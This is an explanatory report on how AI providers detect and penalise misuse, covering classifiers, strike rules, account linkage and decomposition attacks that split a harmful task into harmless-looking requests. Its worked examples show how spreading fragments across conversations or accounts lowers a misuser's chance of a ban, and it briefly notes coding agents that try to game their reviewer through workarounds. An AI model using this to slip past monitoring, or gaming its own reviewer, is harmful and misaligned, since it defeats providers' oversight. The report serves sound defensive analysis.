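# Strike counts and AI misuse spread across conversations and accounts

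## How AI services detect and record misuse

AI services such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini let people send written requests to a large language model and receive its replies. The companies that run these services, called providers, publish rules that forbid uses such as fraud, malware and help with biological or chemical weapons. They enforce these rules by withholding replies, warning customers, and restricting or closing accounts.

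Software does most of the detection. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes detection systems that must process trillions of tokens, the words and pieces of words that make up a model's input and output. No staff of reviewers could read that much. The software's basic output is a flag, a judgement that one request or reply breaks the rules. A flag becomes a strike when the provider records it against a conversation or an account and counts it towards a penalty.

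### From request to flag

OpenAI lists several layers of protection against cyber abuse: refusals the model learned in training, system-level classifiers, and offline detection. The simplest is the model's refusal, which is ordinary text in the same format as any other reply.

A classifier is a separate program, often a language model, that scores text for how likely it is to break a particular rule. When a classifier stops a reply on Anthropic's service, the reply carries a machine-readable code with a policy category such as "cyber", according to Anthropic's developer guide *Handle streaming refusals*. A classifier's flag and the model's own refusal are therefore different events, and either can happen without the other.

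A classifier gives content a score, and the service flags content that scores above a chosen threshold. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, uses such thresholds to filter both prompts and replies in real time. Anthropic can run several classifiers at once, each detecting one type of harm. Within seconds of a flag, Anthropic may add instructions that steer the model's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer altogether. OpenAI may hold back a reply to a user it suspects of a violation while it runs further checks, according to OpenAI's *Safety checks*.

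Running a second model over all traffic costs money, which has shaped how these systems are designed. Anthropic's system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) added 23.7% to the computation needed to serve the model. Its successor, in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), starts with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers inside the model as it works. The probe needs much less computation than the stronger set of classifiers that forms the second stage. The newer system also judges the exchange as a whole, whereas the older one used separate classifiers for the input and output. Google's researchers describe a similar cascade in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), with two thresholds on the probe's score. If the score falls between the thresholds, the text goes to a language model that needs more computation; otherwise, the probe's result stands. Setting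 the thresholds further apart raises the cost because more text goes to the language model.

In a cascade, a request that the first stage classifies as clearly harmless never reaches the more thorough check.

### From flag to record

Microsoft has published one of the fuller accounts of how a company uses classifier results, covering its Azure OpenAI service. The results feed a second system that scores patterns of use. It weighs how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, and whether the behaviour seems intentional. Repeated jailbreak attempts (attempts to make the model break its rules) raise the score. Another AI model then reviews a sample of the suspicious material. If the result is too uncertain, a Microsoft employee may read the text and confirm or correct the flag. Once Microsoft confirms that abuse has passed a threshold, it emails the customer, who can usually explain or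 fix the problem before losing access.

Other providers follow the same outline with different details. Google's *Abuse monitoring* says that automated systems scan Gemini developers' traffic, and that a person may review a project that keeps showing suspicious activity. Anthropic says in *Our Approach to User Safety* that its filters flag some harmless content and miss some harmful content. Providers differ more in how they turn flags into warnings and bans.

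The later stages depend heavily on the first. Microsoft's reviewers can open a customer's text only if the monitoring system has flagged it or placed it in a potentially abusive pattern, and the pattern score draws on what the classifiers found. Reviewers are therefore unlikely to see text from a customer whose requests all score as harmless.

### Conversations, accounts and keys

A record has to be attached to something, and the candidates differ in what they tell a provider.

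A conversation, or session, is one continuous exchange with a model. A new one starts without the earlier text. In a chat app, each conversation has its own entry in a list. The boundaries are less clear for developers, who build their own products on a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the API is stateless by default, so the developer's program sends the entire history again with each new message, and that the developer can even write the model's earlier turns by hand. The provider therefore receives a series of self-contained transcripts. A newer option, still in beta, lets the API keep the conversation, but a thread expires five minutes after its last request.

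An account is the identity under which a customer signs in and pays. A consumer account usually represents one person. An organisation account belongs to a business or other body and may have many members and separate projects. OpenAI's *Managing projects in the API platform* gives a default limit of 2,000 projects per organisation. Programs identify themselves with an API key, a secret string sent with every request. At Anthropic, the key authenticates the account and belongs to one workspace, a subdivision of the organisation. The key shows which account a request came through, but not who typed it.

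That gap is widest when a developer runs an app with thousands of users, because all of their requests reach the provider under one account. To tell them apart, the developer can attach an identifier for each end user. OpenAI asks for a username or email address that has been hashed, or scrambled by a one-way function, so that each person always has the same string but the string does not reveal who they are. For visitors who have not logged in, the developer can use a session ID, which may last only as long as the visit. OpenAI recommends these identifiers but does not require them, and Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* also makes them optional.

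OpenRouter, a company that passes developers' requests on to many different models, warns that requests without an end-user identifier share a single identity with the model provider, so a block that one end user triggers can affect the developer's whole account. Anthropic warns API customers when violations across their entire API account reach certain thresholds, and it can put an organisation on hold while a member's own account remains in good standing. Where a developer does supply identifiers, OpenAI can block one end user without blocking the others, but it also asks the developer to stop blocked users from opening new accounts.

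No identifier can fully settle who is behind an account, because one person can hold several accounts and several people can share one. Computer scientists who study Sybil attacks, in which one actor poses as many, have long distinguished accounts from actors, and *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) applies the distinction to AI services. Linkage is the knowledge that several conversations or accounts belong to one person or group. A provider may have full, partial, or no linkage.

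### Monitors with and without memory

A stateless monitor assesses each request or conversation on its own. An example is a classifier that scores a prompt, acts on the score and then discards it. A stateful monitor keeps evidence from earlier activity and uses it to assess later activity, as Microsoft's pattern scoring does. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes the defender's task as detecting misuse from the stream of queries an attacker sends, when any single query may pass inspection.

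AI services can keep a record of misuse in several ways, such as a running count of strikes. Anthropic also uses what it calls hierarchical summarisation, in which software summarises individual interactions and then examines the summaries for signs of misuse at the account level. According to Anthropic, this helps to find behaviour that looks like a violation only in aggregate, such as automated influence operations.

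A monitoring system can only use data that the provider has stored. On its cloud service, Google ordinarily logs a customer's prompts for abuse monitoring only if a classifier has found something suspicious. For models it designates as "Advanced AI", which include Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, it logs every prompt and response and analyses them afterwards. Under the first policy, requests that looked harmless are missing from that log, so they can't be compared with later ones. Anthropic gives this as its reason for keeping data from its most capable models. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, it argues that sophisticated misuse can run over many sessions and accounts, so analysing each interaction separately and discarding the data at once is not enough. Anthropic is defending its own policy here, and many of its business customers found that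 policy hard to accept.

### How to tell whether a monitor works

Any monitor makes two kinds of error, and researchers measure them separately. In this invented example, a service handles 100,000 harmless conversations and 100 that are misuse, and a monitor sorts them as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |
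| Total | 1,080 | 99,020 | 100,100 |

Recall is the share of actual misuse that the monitor catches, here 80 of 100 cases, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 1,000 of 100,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are actual misuse, here 80 of 1,080, or about 7%. A provider that banned the user behind every flagged case would be wrong more than nine times in ten, despite the monitor's high recall and low false-positive rate.

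The low precision comes from the base rate, the proportion of all traffic that is misuse. If there were 1,000 misuse conversations instead of 100, the same monitor would catch 800 of them and still raise 1,000 false alarms, so precision would rise to 44%. Misuse is rare on a service with many ordinary users, which is one reason for the review stages described above.

Lowering the detection threshold catches more misuse but also flags more innocent people, so a recall figure means little without the false-positive rate. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) reports both. In simulated traffic with a large harmless background, its stateful monitor reached 65.8% recall at a false-positive rate of 1.47%, while the best standard monitor reached 55% at the same rate. The burden of a given false-positive rate also depends on whether it is measured per conversation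 or per user.

Nobody knows for certain which conversations in live traffic are misuse, so providers instead count the replies that a safeguard blocks. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude's chat service, the safeguards in *Constitutional Classifiers* raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Some of those 19 refusals may have been justified, so the figure is only a rough guide to false positives.

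AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures a detector's performance without setting a threshold. It is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A detector that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. AUC is convenient for comparing detectors, but it doesn't reflect the base rate, so a monitor with an AUC above 0.9 can still have precision as poor as that shown in the table.

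### A task in pieces

All of these measures assume that someone has decided what counts as a "case". *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a harmless example of why that is hard. A person with a robotics project might ask one question about battery chemistry, another about motor torque and a third about sensor calibration. The questions are not rewordings of each other and share little vocabulary. Someone who read only one of them would not know about the robot, but the person who asked all three can combine the answers to build it.

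Splitting a harmful task in this way is called decomposition, and each resulting request is a fragment. The harm comes from combining the answers, so no single answer has to break any rule, and a classifier's harmless score for a fragment can be correct. Lowering the classifier's threshold would help little, because it would also flag students and hobbyists who ask the same things for ordinary reasons.

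Monitors detect misuse better when they see more of the history. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tested nine language models as monitors, once with only the latest message and once with everything so far. On decomposed tasks, all nine had a higher AUC with the longer history, by between 0.033 and 0.089. AUC for Gemma, an openly available Google model, rose from 0.909 to 0.961, which means the chance of ranking a harmless case above a harmful one fell from about 9% to about 4%. The data were synthetic, and the harmful requests came from a collection on which earlier researchers had already found the effect, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

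In that test the monitor was given the relevant history. On a real service, the robot builder may ask about batteries in one chat and motors in another without thinking about it, and a misuser may split up requests deliberately or use a second account. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks that unfold over several messages, distinguishes three scopes that a monitor may observe: a single turn, a whole session, or several sessions that the provider is able to link. Each wider scope brings more related requests together, but it also requires the provider to keep more of what its customers write and to identify correctly who wrote it. The unit of counting is the body of activity over which a provider adds up strikes or other evidence. The rest of this report considers whether that unit should be a conversation, an account, or a group of accounts.

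## What a strike count measures

A strike rule turns flags into penalties. Under a hypothetical rule, an account that collects three confirmed violations within 90 days loses access for a week. This rule has six parts: what earns a strike (a confirmed violation), the weight of each strike (one), the threshold (three), the window (90 days), the unit of counting (the account), and the penalty (a week without access). A provider can change each part independently, and most changes affect ordinary users as well as misusers.

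### The parts of a strike rule

A flag does not always lead to a strike. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* says that running into a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says the same about the notice that users see while OpenAI checks a reply. In principle, a user could therefore be blocked several times without receiving a strike. Neither document gives the test for deciding when a block counts as a violation.

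A provider can weight violations so that worse ones count for more. Under OpenAI's rules for developers, a single violation that the company detects with high confidence is enough to reach the threshold and block an end user's identifier from its models completely. OpenAI cannot currently unblock an individual identifier. Weighting by severity probably makes decomposition harder to catch, because even the fragments that a classifier flags will tend to look mild and so add little to the count.

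A window discards strikes after a fixed time, while decay gradually reduces their weight. Suppose a strike loses half its weight every 30 days. An account with strikes on days 0, 30 and 60 then has a total of 0.25 + 0.5 + 1 = 1.75 on day 60. Without decay, the total would be 3. Other rules reset the count to zero after a period of good behaviour, however short.

A rate limit is similar to a strike count, but it counts all requests in a period, whatever they contain, and someone who exceeds it usually only has to wait. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart. In May 2026 a customer of Microsoft's Azure cloud asked why an error message about unusual behaviour had replaced the model's replies. Varshney (2026), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, answered that the abuse detection system had temporarily blocked the customer's service, and that such blocks can follow either very frequent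 requests or activity that sets off policy checks. The error message did not show which of these had happened.

A running suspicion score is a number that the provider raises or lowers as evidence comes in. OpenAI's extra checks on biology and cybersecurity requests seem to use something like this. According to an earlier OpenAI help page, the message a user sees can depend on recent account activity as well as the request, and older messages said that the user's conversations had "multiple flags" for possible risk. Suspicion can thus carry over from one request to the next before OpenAI has found any violation. A provider can also use a score to trigger light measures, such as slower replies, at levels far below what would justify a ban. But if it bans accounts when the score reaches a set value, the score works as a strike rule with fractional strikes.

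### The rules that providers publish

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft describe their penalties in some detail and their thresholds hardly at all.

For ordinary account holders, OpenAI describes penalties that escalate from warnings to temporary suspensions to permanent closure. Some warnings come with a deadline, and OpenAI may close the account if the problem continues past it. Discussing a sensitive topic does not by itself lead to closure. OpenAI does not say how many warnings lead to closure.

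OpenAI's rules for developers are more specific. It sorts requests by risk, and an organisation that repeatedly reaches the high-risk range gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a stated period, "usually seven days", the organisation loses access to the model. OpenAI does not define "repeatedly", and it says the criteria may change with experience or with new models.

OpenAI has separate rules for models it rates High or Critical for cybersecurity risk. Its *Cybersecurity checks* refers to "defined thresholds" of suspicious activity but doesn't state them. An organisation that exceeds these thresholds can lose access temporarily, and the appeals procedure mentions a seven-day period. If the developer supplies identifiers for end users, OpenAI counts activity by user and cuts a user off only after human review and warnings. Otherwise, it counts activity for the whole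 organisation.

Some organisations have zero data retention agreements, under which OpenAI does not keep their prompts and replies. For these organisations it adds blocks on individual requests, but the thresholds still apply, so it must keep some tally of suspicious activity even though it discards the text. A tally takes much less storage than a transcript and reveals less, but nobody can use it later to check whether the flags were right.

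Anthropic lists repeated policy violations among its reasons for a ban, but it does not publish its thresholds for warning API customers. It counts violations across the entire API account, so a business with a million end users will pass any fixed threshold long before a business with a hundred, even if the larger business's users behave better. Anthropic does not say whether the threshold rises with traffic. Its penalties range from a warning to throttling (slowing a customer's access) to termination.

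Anthropic's newest rule about repeated behaviour forbids "sustained and needless" abuse of its models, again without setting a number. Anthropic announced the rule on 8 October in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), and it took effect on 12 November. The company said it was for extreme cases in which users "repeatedly act cruelly" for no discernible purpose, according to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026). The rule is enforced mainly by Claude ending the conversation, according to *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (Sood, 2026). In effect, abuse is then counted within a single conversation, and the user can open another. Anthropic's general penalties, including termination, cover every rule in the policy, so a persistent user could presumably still lose the account.

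Google lists four steps for developers who use its Gemini models: an email to understand the use case, temporary usage limits, temporary suspension and, as a last resort for serious violations, closure of the account. Closure can extend to other Google services. Microsoft may withhold the usual chance to explain or fix a problem if the abuse is severe or recurring. Neither company says how many violations trigger each step. Microsoft's healthcare agent service, a tool for building medical chatbots, comes closest to using a count. It blocks an end user after detecting "multiple problematic prompts" in a short period, and the organisation running the chatbot can lift the block itself.

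Exact numbers are available for two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which carry out software tasks by running commands on a computer. In each, a second model can review risky actions in place of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explain what happens when the reviewer keeps blocking the agent. The table compares these rules with some of the account rules.

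| Rule | What counts | Threshold | Window or reset | Unit of counting | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude API warnings | Policy violations | Not published | Not published | Entire API account | Warning |
| OpenAI API, high-risk requests | Requests in the high-risk range | Not published | Usually seven days to stop | Organisation, or end user if identified | Error and warning, then loss of access |
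| Microsoft healthcare agent | Problematic prompts | "Multiple" | "A short period" | End user | Block |
| Codex Auto-review | Denied actions | 3 in a row, or 10 in total | Any other result ends a run; the total covers the last 50 reviews | One turn | Agent's turn ends |
| Claude Code auto mode | Blocked actions | 3 in a row, or 20 in total | Any allowed action ends a run; the total lasts for the session | One session | A person must approve actions |

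The agent rules exist mainly to protect users from their own agents rather than to prevent misuse, but they show what a complete strike rule looks like, and OpenAI has published figures that suggest how one works in practice. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. The reviewer examined 720 of them and denied seven, or about 1%. If denials occurred at random at that rate, the chance that any given three reviews in a row would all end in denial would be about one in a million. A run of three therefore almost always has a cause, such as an agent repeatedly trying the same forbidden action or a reviewer repeatedly misreading the same harmless task.

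The Codex rule counts denials only within the last 50 reviews, so a long turn does not by itself bring the agent closer to the limit. Claude Code's total has no such window. If the reviewer wrongly blocked 1% of an agent's actions (an invented figure), the agent would on average reach its twentieth block after 2,000 reviewed actions, however well it behaved. The penalty for reaching the limit is mild, since a person only has to approve the next action for automatic review to resume. If no one is available, Claude Code refuses the action but lets the agent continue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, include at least one block.

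Publishing numbers like these does little harm, but a person planning misuse who knew that a provider banned accounts at the third strike could stop after the second. This is presumably part of why providers keep their account thresholds secret. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking how often the rules catch the wrong people. They can only work out what a given type of rule would do.

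### A three-strike rule in numbers

All the inputs in this calculation are invented. A harmless heavy user sends 2,000 requests, and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of them. A misuser splits a harmful task into 40 fragments, and the classifier flags 2% of those. The classifier is fairly good in one sense, because it is twenty times as likely to flag a fragment as a harmless request. Every flag earns one strike, strikes never expire, and the third strike results in a ban.

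If each request has the same chance *p* of a flag, independently of the others, the probability of exactly *k* flags in *n* requests is

C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* requests out of *n*. The chance of a ban is whatever remains after subtracting the chances of zero, one and two flags. For the misuser these are 44.6%, 36.4% and 14.5%, which leaves about 5%. For the heavy user they are 13.5%, 27.1% and 27.1%, which leaves about 32%.

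The rule is about seven times more likely to ban the harmless customer than the misuser. Multiplying requests by flag rate gives two expected flags for the harmless customer and only 0.8 for the misuser. A strike count measures how much someone uses the service as well as how they use it, and here the harmless customer's higher volume outweighs their lower flag rate.

The next table varies the rule. For the last row, the heavy user's requests fall evenly over ten months.

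| Rule | Chance of banning the heavy user | Chance of banning the misuser |
|---|---|---|
| One strike | 86% | 55% |
| Two strikes | 59% | 19% |
| Three strikes | 32% | 5% |
| Five strikes | 5% | 0.1% |
| Three strikes, count returns to zero each month | 1% | 5% if the task takes one month, 0.03% if it is spread over ten |

Lowering the threshold from three to two makes the rule about four times as likely to catch the misuser, but it also bans more than half of the heavy users. If a service had 1,000 such heavy users for every misuser, a two-strike rule would ban about 3,100 harmless customers for each misuser it caught, compared with about 7,100 for a three-strike rule. The lower threshold is better by that measure, but neither would be acceptable as an automatic ban.

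Adding decay helps more. The monthly reset cuts the heavy user's risk from 32% to 1% and has no effect on a misuser who finishes within the month. If each strike instead expires a month after its own date, the heavy user's risk is about 3%, because three strikes can then count together even when they fall in different calendar months. The benefit depends on harmless use being spread out and misuse being quick. A patient misuser gains even more from decay than the heavy user does.

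The provider can also consider how many requests a customer has made. A bare count treats three flags in 40 requests the same as three in 2,000, though they are very different evidence. With the invented flag rates, three flags in 40 requests are about 3,900 times as probable if every request is a fragment as if every request is harmless. Even if only about one such account in 1,000 belonged to a misuser, there would be a roughly 80% chance that this one did. Three flags in 2,000 requests is about what a harmless user would produce, whereas 2,000 fragments would produce about 40 flags.

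Dividing flags by requests has a weakness too. Most people who misuse a service probably also use it for ordinary things, and every ordinary request lowers their rate but doesn't change their count. This is a reason to keep both numbers, and perhaps to look at the rate over short stretches of activity, as Codex does with its last 50 reviews.

The calculation also assumes that flags arrive independently, which is unlikely on a real service. OpenAI warns that its cybersecurity safeguards may occasionally flag legitimate security research, so someone who does such research all day will draw far more false flags than an average user. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of that person's 2,000 requests, they could expect 20 strikes, and a ban would be almost certain without decay. OpenAI also advises users whose content it has withheld to retry allowed requests in a narrower form. If each failed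 attempt counted separately, an honest user could collect several strikes for one question.

### Why strike counts miss a task in pieces

In the example the misuser usually escapes, and that result follows from the inputs. The general argument that strike counts fail against decomposition has three premises:

1. A strike needs a flag.
2. Classifiers seldom flag fragments.
3. The count belongs to a conversation or an account and does not follow the person.

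If all of these claims are true, a misuser can finish a task with few strikes and leave those behind by moving to a new conversation or account. Some of the claims are better supported than others.

A strike requires a flag by definition, but the flag does not have to come from a single request. A stateful monitor can examine a week of an account's activity and flag it as a whole, as Anthropic's account-level summaries are meant to allow. Providers can also act without judging any request. Anthropic may ban an account created from an unsupported location, and its policy separately forbids using stolen payment methods and coordinating malicious activity across accounts. The premise therefore limits strike counts that rely on a request-by-request classifier, but not enforcement in general.

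How often classifiers flag fragments has to be measured, and it will vary with the task and with how finely the misuser divides it. In experiments, models refuse some fragments. The chance of a ban under the three-strike rule is also very sensitive to the flag rate. With 40 fragments, a flag rate of 2% gives a 5% chance of a ban. At a flag rate of 5% the chance is 32%, the same as the heavy user's. It is 78% at 10% and above 99% at 20%. The argument therefore works only if classifiers flag a few per cent of fragments at most.

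There is some evidence against the premise that fragments look innocent. In the synthetic monitoring benchmark described earlier, Gemma usually ranked harmful cases above harmless ones on decomposed tasks, even when given only the latest message. But a provider with millions of users needs a strict threshold, and a monitor with a high AUC can still catch few harmful requests when it is allowed to flag only one harmless request in a thousand. The premise seems plausible for well-chosen fragments under a strict threshold, but doubtful in general.

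A refusal adds to a strike count only if the provider records it as a strike. Counting refusals would raise the misuser's total, but it would also raise the total of every harmless user whose question the model misunderstood and refused.

Even when flags do arrive, they may come too late. At a flag rate of 2%, the third flag comes on average with the 150th fragment, long after a 40-fragment task is over. At 20%, it comes on average with the 15th. OpenAI usually gives API customers seven days between a warning and the loss of access, which lengthens the delay, although it can also stop individual replies immediately. A strike count may therefore identify a misuser correctly without preventing the harm, at least if the person needs to complete the task only once. It is more useful against someone who comes back with further tasks.

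The provider can decide, within limits, whether the count follows the person. If it counts strikes by conversation and the misuser puts each fragment in its own conversation, no conversation can reach three strikes, even if every fragment is flagged. If it counts by account, starting a new conversation doesn't reset the count. Splitting the 40 fragments equally between two accounts lowers the chance that either reaches three strikes from about 5% to 1.4%, unless the provider has linked the accounts and adds their strikes together.

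Anthropic's policy is meant to penalise the person, whichever account they use. It forbids banned users from returning through a new or existing account, and forbids others from giving them access. To enforce these rules, Anthropic still has to recognise the person. On OpenAI's API, developers must do part of this work, because an end user's identifier does not carry over from one API or session to another. A developer who passes the identifier in one place and omits it in another unintentionally splits that user's record.

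Linking more activity helps only up to a point, however. If the provider recognised all of the misuser's conversations and accounts and counted every strike together, the chance of a ban would return to 5%, the same as if the misuser had used a single account from the start. It would go no higher, because combining the counts adds no strikes for fragments that no classifier flagged. To do better than 5% in this example, the provider would have to read the requests together and judge what they add up to.

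### Evidence and deterrence

Providers use strikes to judge a user's intent and to discourage further violations. The same strike often serves both purposes, but they call for different rules.

A strike is evidence of misuse only to the extent that it changes the odds that someone is a misuser. That depends on how much more likely a misuser was to receive it and on the number of requests behind it. A provider that cared only about evidence would weigh each flag separately and combine it with other signs. It would have no reason to tell the user about the flag, and it would reduce the weight of old flags only as they became less informative, not as a reward for good conduct.

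A strike deters a user only if they know about it, understand what caused it, and would lose something by getting another. Vague thresholds weaken the effect on well-meaning users, who can't tell how close they are to a ban. Honest customers learn from a warning that something needs to change, but misusers also learn that the provider has noticed them.

How much a penalty deters someone depends roughly on its likelihood multiplied by its severity. The misuser in the example has a 5% chance of losing an account, which may mean little more than paying for a new one. The harmless heavy user has a 32% chance of losing an account that may hold years of work. The rule therefore gives the harmless user much more reason to be careful, and some such users may avoid legitimate questions about security or biology, a harm that counts of banned accounts would not include.

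Codex's reviewer shows how one rule can handle both purposes in sequence. After a denial, the agent receives the reason and an instruction not to seek the same result by a workaround. Trębacz and colleagues found that Codex then found an acceptable solution in more than half of cases. They also watch for attempts to game the reviewer, and stop the run after repeated denials to make such attempts less likely. The first denial is a correction, and by the third, the denials are evidence that correction isn't working. This is easier with an agent than with a customer, because the reviewer can explain its denials freely and a mistaken stop wastes only some time.

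Anthropic's rule against cruelty to its models is meant almost entirely to deter. The cruelty is visible in the text, so there is little hidden intent to infer, and repetition is part of what the rule forbids. Strike counts suit this kind of misuse, as well as spam and long series of openly forbidden requests, because each act shows what the user is doing. A user who splits up a harmful task reveals much less in each act and may never repeat a recognisable offence.

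One way out is for the provider to use unconfirmed flags only to choose which accounts to review, and to ban accounts only for violations that the review confirms. Microsoft does roughly this on Azure, where flagged patterns lead to further review before the customer hears anything. On a large service the review has to be mostly automatic, since Anthropic alone banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, or nearly 8,000 a day, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). A 32% chance of review would do the harmless heavy user little damage if the review were accurate and discreet. Such a review would also let the provider lower the threshold. If a single strike started a review, the misuser's chance of facing one would rise from 5% to 55%, though 86% of heavy users would face one too, and a reviewer who saw only the flagged fragment might still find nothing wrong with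 it.

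## How harmless requests add up to a harmful result

When someone splits a harmful task into smaller requests, the harm comes from combining the answers, so a reviewer who finds nothing wrong with one of those requests may well be right.

A hypothetical quiz show illustrates the problem. The prize is in one of eight boxes. Each box is large or small, red or blue, and on the top or bottom shelf, and no two match on all three. The show's AI assistant may give hints but must not say which box holds the prize. A contestant who asks whether the box is large, whether it is red and whether it is on the top shelf can identify it from the three answers.

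### What counts as decomposition

A person decomposes a harmful task when all of these conditions hold:

1. The service would refuse a direct request for the whole task.
2. Each fragment is permissible on its own.
3. No single answer is enough to complete the task.
4. The combined answers are enough.

The formal definition in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* requires only that requests *q*₁ to *q*ₖ together accomplish a harmful aim *h* and that none of them does so alone. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* also requires that the service would refuse the harmful task if asked directly, that each request is permissible on its own, and that the attacker cannot complete the task without the service.

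A request is "permissible" here if the service should allow it when it is judged without any history. Requests that a classifier should have stopped but missed do not count.

The fourth condition should be read broadly, because a model's answers may be enough to cause harm only in combination with what the misuser already has. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, 2024) point out that many harmful tasks combine difficult but harmless work with an easy, harmful step. A misuser can take the difficult part to a capable model that refuses harmful requests, and do the rest with a weaker model that does not refuse them. Jones and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly aligned model could enable harm without producing a malicious output.

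The misuser must also know how the parts fit together. *LLM Censorship* (2023), by David Glukhov and colleagues, makes this point about a technique it calls "mosaic prompts". It represents a forbidden text as *w* = *S*(*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ), where the *e*s are permissible pieces and *S* is the structure that joins them. Every text can be broken down into letters, which no useful service could refuse to print. But only someone who already knows the text can put its letters in order, so the letters tell them nothing new. Decomposition is therefore a threat mainly where the structure is easier to obtain than the pieces. The idea is older than language models, and the paper cites an Isaac Asimov story in which several robots each perform a step that seems innocent to them, and a person is poisoned as a result.

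### Jailbreaks and gradual escalation

In the quiz, a jailbreak would trick the assistant into naming the box. Gradual escalation would get the same reply over several messages in one chat. The user would begin with innocent messages and ask for the box last, after the conversation had made the request seem normal. Li and colleagues describe this as earlier turns changing how the model interprets later ones. Starting a new conversation would remove the effect.

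| | Jailbreak | Gradual escalation | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does any single reply break the rules? | Yes | Yes, a late one | No |
| Must the requests share a conversation? | No | Yes | No |
| Would a perfect filter on single replies stop it? | Yes | Yes | No |

No such filter exists, and real ones miss many jailbreaks. The last row shows what a provider could hope to gain by improving its filter. A successful jailbreak leaves at least one forbidden reply in the logs, and the provider might issue a strike later if a better classifier finds it. If a user instead splits the task well into harmless requests, the logs contain only replies that the provider would still allow.

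Some jailbreaks disguise a forbidden request by splitting up its wording and relying on the model to reassemble it. This is not decomposition, because the reply is still forbidden and an output filter can catch it.

Some researchers use these terms differently. Li and colleagues call every attack in their survey a "multi-turn jailbreak", including those that divide a task among separate sessions, and they classify decomposition within a single chat as escalation. Their usage is consistent because they judge success by a final text, which the attacker may have assembled from many replies. However, a "jailbreak success rate" can therefore refer to forbidden replies in one paper and to assembled results in another.

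### Harm as leaked information

If no reply is forbidden, a provider needs some other way to say how much harm the replies do. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, propose measuring what the asker learns. They take a forbidden question with a known correct answer, and compare the probability that the asker gives to that answer before and after using the service:

leak = *p*(after) × log [*p*(after) / *p*(before)]

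The logarithm measures how far the asker's belief has moved. Without the multiplier in front, a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 would score the same as a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, though an asker at 0.009 still knows almost nothing. With the multiplier, the two leaks score 1.98 and 0.02, using natural logarithms.

A contestant who starts with no idea which box is right gives each one a probability of 1/8. The first hint raises the right box's probability to 1/4, a leak of 0.17. The total leak is 0.69 after two hints and 2.08 after three, when the contestant is certain, so most of it comes from the third hint.

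Glukhov and colleagues then prove that if no single answer can leak more than ε on average, whatever the asker believed beforehand, *k* answers leak at most *k*ε, plus a term for dependence between the answers. That term is zero if, for example, the model's replies are deterministic. In the quiz, one hint can leak at most 0.69, which happens when the contestant has already narrowed the choice to two boxes. Three hints together leak exactly three times that amount.

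A provider that wants to cap the total leak over 100 questions must therefore hold each answer to about a hundredth of the cap. The limit can't depend on earlier questions, because the proof assumes that the asker can spread them across separate conversations. A provider that could see all of a person's requests might instead answer the early ones freely and refuse only the one that would exceed the cap. Whether a provider counts by conversation or by person thus affects how much it can safely say, as well as whom it catches.

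One way to enforce the limit is to withhold answers at random. The service gives its real reply with probability *t* and an empty one otherwise, where *t* is ε divided by the largest possible leak from one answer. To keep the total leak from three hints in the quiz show to at most 0.1, *t* would be about 0.05, and the assistant would answer roughly one question in 21. Honest askers would also benefit less from the service, in the same proportion.

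Glukhov and colleagues also derive a more general trade-off that holds for any method of enforcing the limit. An honest user can learn a lot from an answer only if what they want to know is largely separate from the harmful knowledge, or if the answer would push an attacker towards a harmless conclusion. The limit therefore mainly restricts people whose legitimate work overlaps with something dangerous, such as security researchers and biologists. For someone asking about recipes, the bound on what they can learn is so loose that it implies no loss of useful information.

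The trade-off is convincing as a limit on what any safeguard can do, but it doesn't come close to providing a usable one. A provider would need a list of every harmful question and some idea of what attackers already believe. The experiments avoided both problems by using multiple-choice questions and using small language models as the attackers, because researchers can read a model's probabilities directly. Carrying out a harmful plan also takes much more than knowing the right answer to such a question.

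In an earlier version of the paper, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024), a decomposition attack of about six requests drew between 0.03 and 0.34 flags on average, depending on the subject and on the model that wrote the questions. An automated jailbreak drew between 0.13 and 2.07. The decomposition figures mean that roughly 0.5% to 6% of requests were flagged. At those rates, a misuser who sent 40 fragments would have roughly a 0.1% to 40% chance of a ban under the three-strike rule in the previous section. The premise that classifiers seldom flag fragments held in these tests, but the flag rate was not always low enough to keep the misuser safe from a ban. The flags came from a single openly available classifier, and a provider's own might do better or worse.

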